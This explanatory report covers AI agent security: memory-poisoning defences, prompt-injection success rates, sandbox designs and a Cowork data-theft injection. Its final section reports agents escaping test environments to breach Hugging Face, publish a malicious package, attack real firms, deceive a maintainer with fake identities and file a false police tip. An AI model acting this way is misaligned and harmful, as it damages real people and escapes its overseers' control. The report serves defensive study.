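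These rates are high partly because agents are supposed to act on stored preferences. In the main tests, the system prompt included an instruction to put these preferences above default guidelines. Removing that instruction made little difference, as the attack still succeeded in 94.4% of trials with GPT-5 mini and Claude and in all trials with Gemini. Labeling the risky tool as harmful in its name and description, or adding 100 harmless entries to the memory, also did little to reduce the attack's success. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist the attack better.

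Xu and colleagues then stored developers' rules separately from users' preferences and told the model that the rules always take priority. With LangChain, the attack's success rate fell to 8.3% for GPT-5 mini and 2.8% for Claude, but only to 63.9% for Gemini. With LlamaIndex, it was 5.6% for GPT-5 mini, 58.3% for Claude and 100% for Gemini. Under the same defence, the attack therefore succeeded against the same Claude model about twenty times as often with LlamaIndex as with LangChain, so a test with either kit would have poorly predicted the result with the other. Summarising conversations before storing them kept more than a third of the malicious instructions out of memory, but every instruction that got through still worked.

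Summaries can also hide where information came from. Suppose the office assistant reads an outside document in March and saves a note that the caterer has a new bank account. In June it retrieves only the note. Because the assistant wrote the note, it would pass a check on authorship. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, address this by recording which earlier entries influenced each new one. Their system still lets the agent recall the note, but refuses a sensitive action, such as a payment, if its justification can be traced to outside material. They trust the user's prompts, entries the user explicitly authorises and the keys that sign entries. They give the results of audited tools an intermediate status and treat web pages, third-party documents and messages from agents outside the firm's control as untrusted.

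The main results for MemLineage come from a scripted test with no live model. An undefended agent failed against all three kinds of attack, signatures on entries stopped one kind, and MemLineage stopped all three. Because the script also fixed the attacker's moves, these results show mainly that the rule works when the record of influences is right. The tests with live models were small. In a two-session task much like the caterer example, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the unwanted email in 5 of 20 trials (25%) without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

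The system has to estimate how strongly one entry influenced another, and it ignores links that fall below a threshold. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the link at the Kth rewriting has weight

w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The weight is 0.9 for the first rewriting but about 0.22 for the fifth. With a threshold of 0.30, the system would catch the note in March but could lose track of its origin after the assistant revised it several times. The recommended threshold for a system that allows five rewritings is 0.10 or lower.

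*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating influence by trusting only what the user types and exact values confirmed at a gate. The model that plans the work and calls the tools receives placeholders for everything else, while a second model, which has no tools, searches the hidden text. Before a hidden value can reach a sensitive tool, the gate shows the value, its source and the user's original instruction to a person or another language model, who accepts or refuses the value.

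They prove two guarantees and check the proofs by computer. One is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something accepted for that tool. The other compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same user input and starting conditions but may have different hidden text:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is everything the gate displays, together with the decisions, and Beh is the planning model's operations, tool calls and replies. So hidden text can change the agent's behaviour only by changing something at the gate. Neither guarantee ensures that an accepted value is correct. An acceptance also covers a value and a tool, but not a particular task, so once someone accepts an account number for the payment tool, the assistant can use it to pay a different invoice.

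Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which one tool result plants text that stays dormant until a later session. Without a defence, attacks never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded up to 80% of the time against Kimi K2.5, depending on the type of memory. No attack succeeded against PerMIT when a language model made the decisions at the gate. Even when the gate accepted everything, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, which suggests that hiding the text provided most of the protection. The researchers left the search for text that could fool the deciding model to future work. A person at the gate may not be more careful, since Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts multiplied.

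PerMIT also lets users share memory entries, which others can use without confirmation once enough people have accepted them. In a test with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted injections became usable without confirmation. Jiang and colleagues prove limits on how often a bad entry can become usable this way, but the limits depend on how reliably reviewers catch bad entries. Their simulations show a higher risk when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model might.

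MemLineage and PerMIT both assume that the user's input can be trusted, but in the phishing exercise the employee pasted a prompt that came from an attacker. MemLineage would not trace that prompt to an outside source. PerMIT would accept the attacker's address because it would treat it as text the user typed. The credentials came from a file, so PerMIT should still stop them at the gate if the firm had classed the outgoing connection as sensitive. But the gate would also display the user's instruction, which asked for this transfer. Xu and colleagues do not trust user input, but an office assistant that treated all of its user's requests as hostile would be useless.

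### How often injections succeed

Researchers measure a model's resistance to injection by counting successful attacks, both on a single attempt and over many. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, supplied the benchmarks behind most of the figures here. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. VentureBeat reports on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and TechFeed, a Japanese news site, covers Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

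| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding task, without safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming benchmark | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
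| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | TechFeed |

The benchmark changed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so the table does not show that Opus 4.8 was weaker. TechFeed reports that Anthropic, Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes developed the newer benchmark, which has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, after Claude models had reached nearly perfect scores on the older one. The most recent results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, which reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

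An attacker loses very little when an injection fails, so they can keep trying. Someone whose first email to the office assistant fails can send another, and the firm may never notice either email. In the Opus 4.7 test, the attacker could adapt the text in response to earlier failures. An attacker can also try once against each of many targets. If the 0.2% rate for Opus 5 held in practice, sending one email to each of 1,000 firms would lead to about two successful injections.

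The rates grow more slowly than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. For Opus 4.5, a rate of 4.7% on one attempt would then rise to 38% after ten and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeeded half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest, the average success rate would be 5% for a single attempt and would never exceed 10%, however many attempts were made. A firm cannot tell from the average whether its own agent operates in a scenario that is easy to attack.

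Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks depended heavily on the setting. It resisted every attack in a restricted coding task but eventually failed most of the time when operating a screen. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's added safeguards lowered the failure rate in the screen test from 78.6% to 57.1%. A single success rate for "the model" therefore omits the effects of the setting and safeguards. The injection tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 explicitly cover more than one model. They include a fallback in which a classifier can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, which then answers instead.

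The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on an Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios. It also cites OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The two are compatible because, even if the 129 trials were independent, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence.

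A model can also become better at ignoring hostile text in what it reads without becoming more suspicious of its user. In the coding and computer-use tests in its system card, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Anthropic ran these tests without its production safeguards. An attacker who finds that the office assistant ignores instructions in emails may do better by persuading the employee to paste those instructions into the chat.

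## Sandboxing: limiting what the agent's code can reach

A successful injection can do harm only through what the agent can reach. Suppose a stranger's email leads the office assistant to write a script that gathers every file it can find and sends them to an outside address. The script runs in a sandbox that contains only the shared folder and has no network connection, so it can gather only the files in that folder and can't send them.

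The strength of a sandbox depends mainly on what it shares with its host, the computer it runs on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can use the disk or the network only through requests to the kernel, known as system calls, and a flaw in how the kernel handles one of these calls can give the program control of the whole machine.

### Three layers of isolation

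The lightest layer is a process sandbox, which runs the agent's commands on the host's own kernel but has the kernel block access to certain files and connections. macOS includes one called Seatbelt, and Linux users can install one called bubblewrap. Programs that a sandboxed command starts inherit its limits, so a script cannot escape by launching another script. But sandboxed code still makes system calls to the kernel that the rest of the computer uses. The documentation of gVisor, an open-source sandbox for containers, describes such code as "one system call away from host compromise". A developer can block the calls that a program doesn't need, but this is hard for an agent that writes its own scripts, because nobody knows in advance which calls those scripts will make.

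An ordinary container shares the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel between the script and the host's kernel, a program called the Sentry that reimplements the Linux system calls. When a script requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry returns it from its own table without involving the host. When a request does need the host, the Sentry makes its own calls from a short permitted list and never passes the script's call straight through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which have no code in common. The drawback is that a script cannot use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers have not reimplemented.

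A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. A program called a hypervisor uses the processor's hardware protections to isolate the virtual machine from the host. gVisor's developers call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", but each one has to boot a full operating system and usually reserves memory in advance. gVisor's *Security Model* disputes that virtualisation hardware by itself makes a system safer. The host has to simulate devices such as disks for the virtual machine, and the software that does this can also have exploitable flaws. The ranking from process sandbox to virtual machine is therefore a reasonable guide only when developers have configured all three with equal care.

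Careless configuration matters more as models improve. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested models in containers with known weaknesses deliberately added. Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of its trials, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in each of the 18 tasks. The paper advises developers to treat a plain container as insufficient and cites the British National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum.

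### File mounts and egress control

Blocking all access would be safe but would make the agent useless, so developers deliberately let it reach some things outside the sandbox. A mount makes a folder on the host appear inside the sandbox, and a script that edits a file there edits the real file. Claude Cowork offers three kinds of mount: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The firm could mount its signed contracts read-only and its working spreadsheets without deletion, although a script that cannot delete a spreadsheet may still be able to overwrite its contents. Anthropic also warns that a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it. The software must find where a link leads before checking whether that location is allowed.

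Writable mounts also let a session affect what happens after it ends. Claude Code reads its settings from files on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that if a sandboxed session can write to those files, it can leave commands that run without a sandbox at the next launch. This resembles the earlier flaw with downloaded project settings, except that here the agent could write the settings. Anthropic's sandbox software automatically blocks writes to some of these files, but users have to block writes to the others.

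Sandboxes often restrict reading less than writing. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's built-in sandbox can by default change files only in the working folder but can read nearly the whole computer. Private files then stay private only if egress control prevents the code from sending them out.

In Claude Code, a sandboxed command has no direct internet connection. Its traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the requested domain against a list of approved domains. If the domain isn't on the list, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow the connection, or blocks it if an administrator has chosen that setting. The built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it checks the requested domain but not the data being sent. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as GitHub's can allow data to leak, and that code may be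 able to disguise its real destination. An organisation that needs more certainty can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

File rules and network rules depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reasons that an agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, while an agent with open file access could alter the system to gain network access. The office assistant's scripts are fairly safe because they have neither. If the employee wanted them to fetch exchange rates, the firm would have to approve one address, and the scripts might then be able to send anything in the shared folder to it.

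### Different sandboxes for different users

Anthropic chose a different layer for each of its three main products, partly based on how much it could expect each product's users to notice.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork, as first released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | The user's computer |
| Isolation | Temporary container with gVisor | Process sandbox | Virtual machine |
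| What the code can change | Files that last for one session | The working folder | Folders the user connects |
| Must the user judge commands? | No | Yes, for exceptions | No |

Because claude.ai never runs code on the user's machine, its container mainly protects Anthropic's servers and isolates customers from one another. It also limits what the product can do, since the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot open files on the user's disk.

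Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can read a shell command and judge its risks. At first the agent could read freely but needed the user's approval for everything else, and within weeks many users were approving requests without much attention. Anthropic then added the process sandbox, where most commands run without a prompt, and permission prompts fell by 84%. This figure measures interruptions, not how much safer users became. Fewer prompts help security indirectly, because users may read each one more carefully.

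Commands can run outside the sandbox in two ways that a user could easily overlook. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask the user for permission to run it again outside. Administrators can disable both behaviors. The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's own file tools follow separate permission rules, and tool servers, which are programs that supply extra tools to the agent, run on the host without a sandbox. Anthropic therefore considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for unattended work and tells users to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a wider version of the process sandbox.

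OpenAI made similar choices for Codex. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the usual mode for local work, in which the agent can read files, edit them within its workspace and run routine commands, with network access off by default. The sandbox sets the technical limits, and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask to cross them. The user can answer these requests or assign eligible ones to a second agent. The second agent sees only requests to cross the limits, so a destructive edit inside the workspace goes ahead without review.

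The main difference from Claude Code is that Codex applies its sandbox automatically, while Claude Code's users turn theirs on with a command. Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex Sandbox*, describes the Codex approach as opt-out. Codex also has a mode that enforces nothing locally because it is meant for agents already running inside a container. If someone selects that mode outside a container, the agent has no sandbox.

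Outsiders have trouble comparing such products in detail. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex on Linux used one kernel feature to restrict file access and another to block network calls, but OpenAI now tells Linux users in its documentation to install bubblewrap. Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, so it is hard to know how far to trust them, and praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

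### Inside or outside the virtual machine

Anthropic designed Cowork for office workers, many of whom cannot tell a safe shell command from a dangerous one, so it wanted a boundary that would hold without asking them anything. In the first version, the whole agent, including its loop, ran inside a virtual machine, while the user's credentials stayed outside in the host's password store. Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that can run a command without restrictions, and an injected prompt or a tired user might cause it to do so. The first version of Cowork had no such process, so nothing in it could exempt a command from the restrictions.

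With this design, when the virtual machine did not start, the agent did not start either, and the user was left with a frozen program. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. The agent could then reply even when the virtual machine crashed, and could help the user find out why. Claude Code handles the same kind of failure by running commands without protection, whereas Cowork keeps the protection and cannot run code.

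Anthropic says the move had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. That is true of the code, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* also places file access and web fetching on the host. A mistake in the permission system for these would once have exposed only the virtual machine and the connected folders, but could now expose the user's computer. In the Department of Defense's terms, the harness has become a larger part of the trusted computing base. The move does improve security in one way, because a script in the virtual machine can no longer tamper with the harness that is supposed to check it.

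Anthropic moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine for more practical reasons. They were harder to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine tended to break the software they depended on. Some also had to run on the host because they needed to connect to a database or another program on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats a local tool server like any other program a user installs, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. A firm that approves a tool server is therefore trusting the server's supplier with the employee's computer, because the sandbox no longer limits what the server can do.

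The virtual machine was also weaker than Anthropic had described. In May 2026 the company wrote that only the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder on the host were visible from inside. Two months later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that an agent could escape a local session because the virtual machine shared the Mac's entire disk through a writable mount and relied on its own kernel to keep the agent away from it. With such a mount, a flaw in that kernel is enough to expose the host's files, and the virtual machine loses much of its advantage over a process sandbox.

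The Next Web reports that Anthropic did not directly fix this problem, but that later versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default. Anthropic now runs the loop and the code of these sessions in a temporary sandbox on its servers, and keeps local execution for existing desktop installations. However, a cloud session can still act on the user's computer while the desktop application is open. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists local files, local tool servers, the browser and screen control among the things the session can use.

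### A leak through an approved address

Cowork's first design allowed outgoing traffic only to listed domains, a rule that Willison (2026) describes as protection against injections that steal data. The list included Anthropic's own address, because the product cannot work without reaching the model. In January 2026, days after the launch, the security firm PromptArmor showed that access to this address was enough to steal files without escaping the sandbox, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

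A document in the user's connected folder contained hidden instructions and a credential for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. Every part of the sandbox worked as designed. The virtual machine confined the code, the mount exposed only the folder the user had chosen, and the proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic was on its list of permitted destinations.

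Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but concluded that an entry is better understood as a grant of every function anyone can use at that address. The engineers approved the address so that the agent could call the model. This also let the agent upload files to any customer's account, because the same address offered both functions. In Lampson's terms, the attacker, not the caller, determined what went into a legitimate channel.

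The case also complicates Hempel and colleagues' assumption that the connection to an honest model provider can count as part of the agent. Anthropic did not collude with anyone, and the attacker was another of its customers. A trustworthy provider can still run a service through which one customer's data can reach another.

To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to Anthropic's address and passes only those carrying the credential issued to that session. Anthropic could not easily have made this check on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other program, and its origin can be identified only at the virtual machine. The company also draws a lesson about its own code, since the component that failed was a proxy it had written itself, while the hypervisor and other long-established components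 held.

The fix works for one address whose owner knows exactly what it offers. Other approved addresses need separate checks. Suppose the firm approves its online accounting service so the assistant's scripts can fetch exchange rates. If the service lets any customer receive uploaded documents at the same address, an attacker can open an account there to receive the firm's documents. The firm could ask the service for a separate address that only supplies rates, or place a proxy in front of it that permits only that request. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to allow outgoing traffic only to approved endpoints. This is sound advice, but whoever approves an endpoint also needs to know what it accepts and from whom, since an address where anyone can register deserves more suspicion than a server that only the firm uses.

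### What isolation hides and what it cannot judge

Isolation also makes it harder for organisations to monitor what the agent's code does. Many organisations install software on employees' computers that watches running programs for signs of an attack. This software can detect Cowork's virtual machine only as a single process and cannot inspect what runs inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but accepts that this does not replace live monitoring. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* describes a significant gap in the university's ability to investigate incidents, watch for misuse and meet compliance rules. It quotes Anthropic's advice not to enable Cowork for regulated work that requires an audit trail. Running the code in the cloud does not solve the problem, since monitoring software on a laptop cannot observe a server elsewhere. If the office assistant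 ran in the cloud and a client's file went missing, the firm would depend on its supplier's records to find out what had happened.

Stricter sandboxes also break useful programs, and users usually respond by making exceptions. Docker, which many developers use to run containers, does not work inside Claude Code's process sandbox, so Anthropic suggests listing it among the commands that run outside. Each exception gives the agent back some of the access that the sandbox had removed. Over months, these exceptions can add up to more access than anyone decided the agent should have.

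Sandboxes limit what code can do, regardless of whether a permitted action serves the user. gVisor's developers state that an attacker who takes over a program in the sandbox still has access to whatever the sandbox is configured to allow, and that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture". Because the limits don't depend on an action's purpose, they remain dependable when an employee has been deceived, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. But a block on outgoing connections would also stop an employee who had a good reason to send a file to a new supplier. If the office assistant's scripts may write to the shared folder, the sandbox will allow them to correct the caterer's account number in a spreadsheet or to replace it with a forger's.

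## What agents did when test environments did not hold them

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. The most serious cases came from cybersecurity tests, in which an agent tries to break into a practice target, often to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. To measure the most each model could do, the testers ran the agents without the safeguards that block such work in released products. The test environment was therefore the main protection against agents whose task was to find weaknesses in computer systems.

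### A package service with a way out

ExploitGym is a test with 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in containers that had no direct internet connection. Because agents often need to install software, the containers could fetch packages from Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service that could itself fetch material from outside. Many containers used the same credential for it. OpenAI expected the network rules to keep agents off the internet, with the package service as a controlled exception.

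According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents misused this exception in two ways. The shared credential let them write to the service as well as read from it, so they left notes there for agents in other containers. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to make it contact outside addresses for them.

Agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tasks. They found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet, used them, and exploited flaws in the platform's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several groups of machines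 in less than 13 hours. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI led its staff to ExploitGym, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The agents had triggered the alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was not part of their route to Hugging Face. If they had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

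### Warnings from May to July

Agents had been misusing the package service for two months by then, and OpenAI's staff had seen some of it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach the internet through the service and began leaving notes in it | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed some notes and some forbidden internet access |
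| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential and blocked the known flaws |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day after testing resumed | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

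The response in June is the hardest to defend, because the investigators already knew that agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The managers in charge of incident response did not know how significant the messages were. In July OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about but kept the service connected, and agents soon found another flaw. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

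Much of this seems to have started with tasks that agents could not finish properly. The agent that tried to reach the internet on 8 May had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Difficulty may have had this effect partly because agents spend longer on hard tasks, since OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the exchange the longer they were allowed to reason.

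The research model had also done some of its training while it could get out through the service. OpenAI reviewed one training run and found that the model tried to probe the surrounding infrastructure more often as training went on. Some of these attempts completed the task and earned a reward, which made the model more likely to repeat them. The weak boundary in May therefore probably contributed to the agents crossing it in July.

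### Why blocking direct access failed

OpenAI concluded that denying agents direct internet access is not enough when they can reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that lead outside. The point can be put as a graph. Write x → y if x can send requests to y. The network rules removed the arrow from the container to the internet, but left this path:

container → package service → internet

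An agent may be able to reach anything at the end of such a path, however many arrows the path has. A reviewer who reads only the container's own network rules checks only the first arrow. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's graph of untrusted inputs follows influence inwards toward a privileged action, and the same method works outwards from the sandbox.

Deciding which arrows to draw is difficult. Artifactory's software was supposed to prevent agents from sending requests wherever they liked, but it had flaws, unknown to its developer, that let them. A cautious reviewer would assume that an agent can take over any service it can connect to, and so can reach every destination open to that service. This rule would have revealed the path to the internet without anyone knowing about the flaws, but it also treats many sound services as openings. The office assistant's scripts have no network connection,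 but the rule would count them as connected to the internet if the firm let them install packages through an internal service or use a shared folder that copies itself to an online storage account.

Storage can also connect one run to a later one. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no memory between calls would have prevented this, but the service kept files after the run that created them ended.

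OpenAI at first denied these research containers all outbound access, removed Artifactory from the platform and required a small virtual machine around each workload. In its new design, two separate layers of network control surround risky code, and high-risk tests are not allowed direct or indirect internet access. Tests that need online material must use a service that supplies stored copies. OpenAI has also extended automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. It calculates that the new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This figure probably overstates how early the monitor would detect a new incident, because an incident is easier to recognise once it has been studied.

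### Tests that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes its review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six used environments from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The agents did not need to exploit any flaw to get out, because the only boundary was that statement in the prompt.

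Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and found the three incidents the next day. By the time it published its account, it had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The three incidents involved three models. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on.

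Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to reach its fictional target. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had installed it by then. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned that the internet it could see was probably simulated.

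The third model was an internal research model. Its environment shut down the practice target on schedule after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic saw cautious grounds for hope in these three cases because only the newest model had stopped by itself. In its follow-up of 9 September, however, Anthropic reports that it restarted the research model repeatedly from the point where the model had recognised the company. The model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of these replays, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

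The first search had also missed some records, and in August Anthropic found one more incident in them, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own practice target and tried to abandon the task, but an error in the harness made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into an outside system, harvested credentials and read one person's private information. A working exit in the harness might have prevented this. When Anthropic gave the research model an exit in replays, the model always left the task within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

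### What made the agents stop

Anthropic found which kinds of information changed the agents' behaviour by replaying incidents. It edited the record of what the model had seen just before a harmful action, then let the model continue.

| Model | What Anthropic added to the record | Replays in which the model stopped or held back |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a long-established business | 33% |
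| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 77% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope, three turns earlier | 40% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, immediately before the action | 90% |

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the target was real, so evidence of this made almost no difference to it. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had granted it, the model always answered that nobody had. The harness had not included that question during the run.

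Mythos 5 responded differently. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and they judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly reasoned that the systems were real for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point where the model committed to publishing the package. With stronger evidence that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped publishing by the original route only when told outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

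The scope reminder lost more than half its effect in three turns. These runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an instruction given at the start would have had thousands of turns to fade. A network rule does not weaken over the course of a run.

Even so, the wording of the prompt can help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, a model that sees signs of a real connection could reconcile them with the prompt by concluding that the internet is fake. The instruction still applies if the connection is open.

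Anthropic also asks testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, to have the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses under close supervision, and to confirm that the task has a solution. By default, the environment's only outbound connection should be to the model's own service, and the credentials for that service should be kept outside the environment. The company found that it had been relying on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and it now uses a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the harness runs the tool call.

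### Internet access that the testers intended

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and expected them to use it to download tools. In 10 of the runs, the agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, some of them against real people and organisations. The virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems throughout, so the agents exceeded what they were authorised to do but not what the test environment technically allowed.

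In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a project maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had seen no clearer example of an agent behaving in a sustained and possibly deceptive way toward a real person without being specifically instructed to. Agents also left accounts and messages on the site that agents in later runs found and used.

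AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the agents had been active since 25 July. The software that detected them was general-purpose and not designed to follow the test.

AISI had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the task appeared to have no solution within its scope, but agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still went outside that scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In a passage of its technical report that Willison quotes, AISI acknowledges that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.

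AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each test. It is building narrower network controls into its simulated networks and adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. Narrower controls will be hard to write for this kind of case because agents also get tools from the site where the agent approached the maintainer, so a list of approved addresses would probably include it. A rule that let agents download from the site but not post to it would have stopped the fake identities, but it would also prevent any test that requires an agent to contribute code.

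### Getting round a limit in a tool

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the summer's incidents and found minimal real-world effects.

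IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used an online form to send a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Any visitor could have used the form, so no network rule or password blocked the agent. It needed a rule about which real-world forms it could submit.

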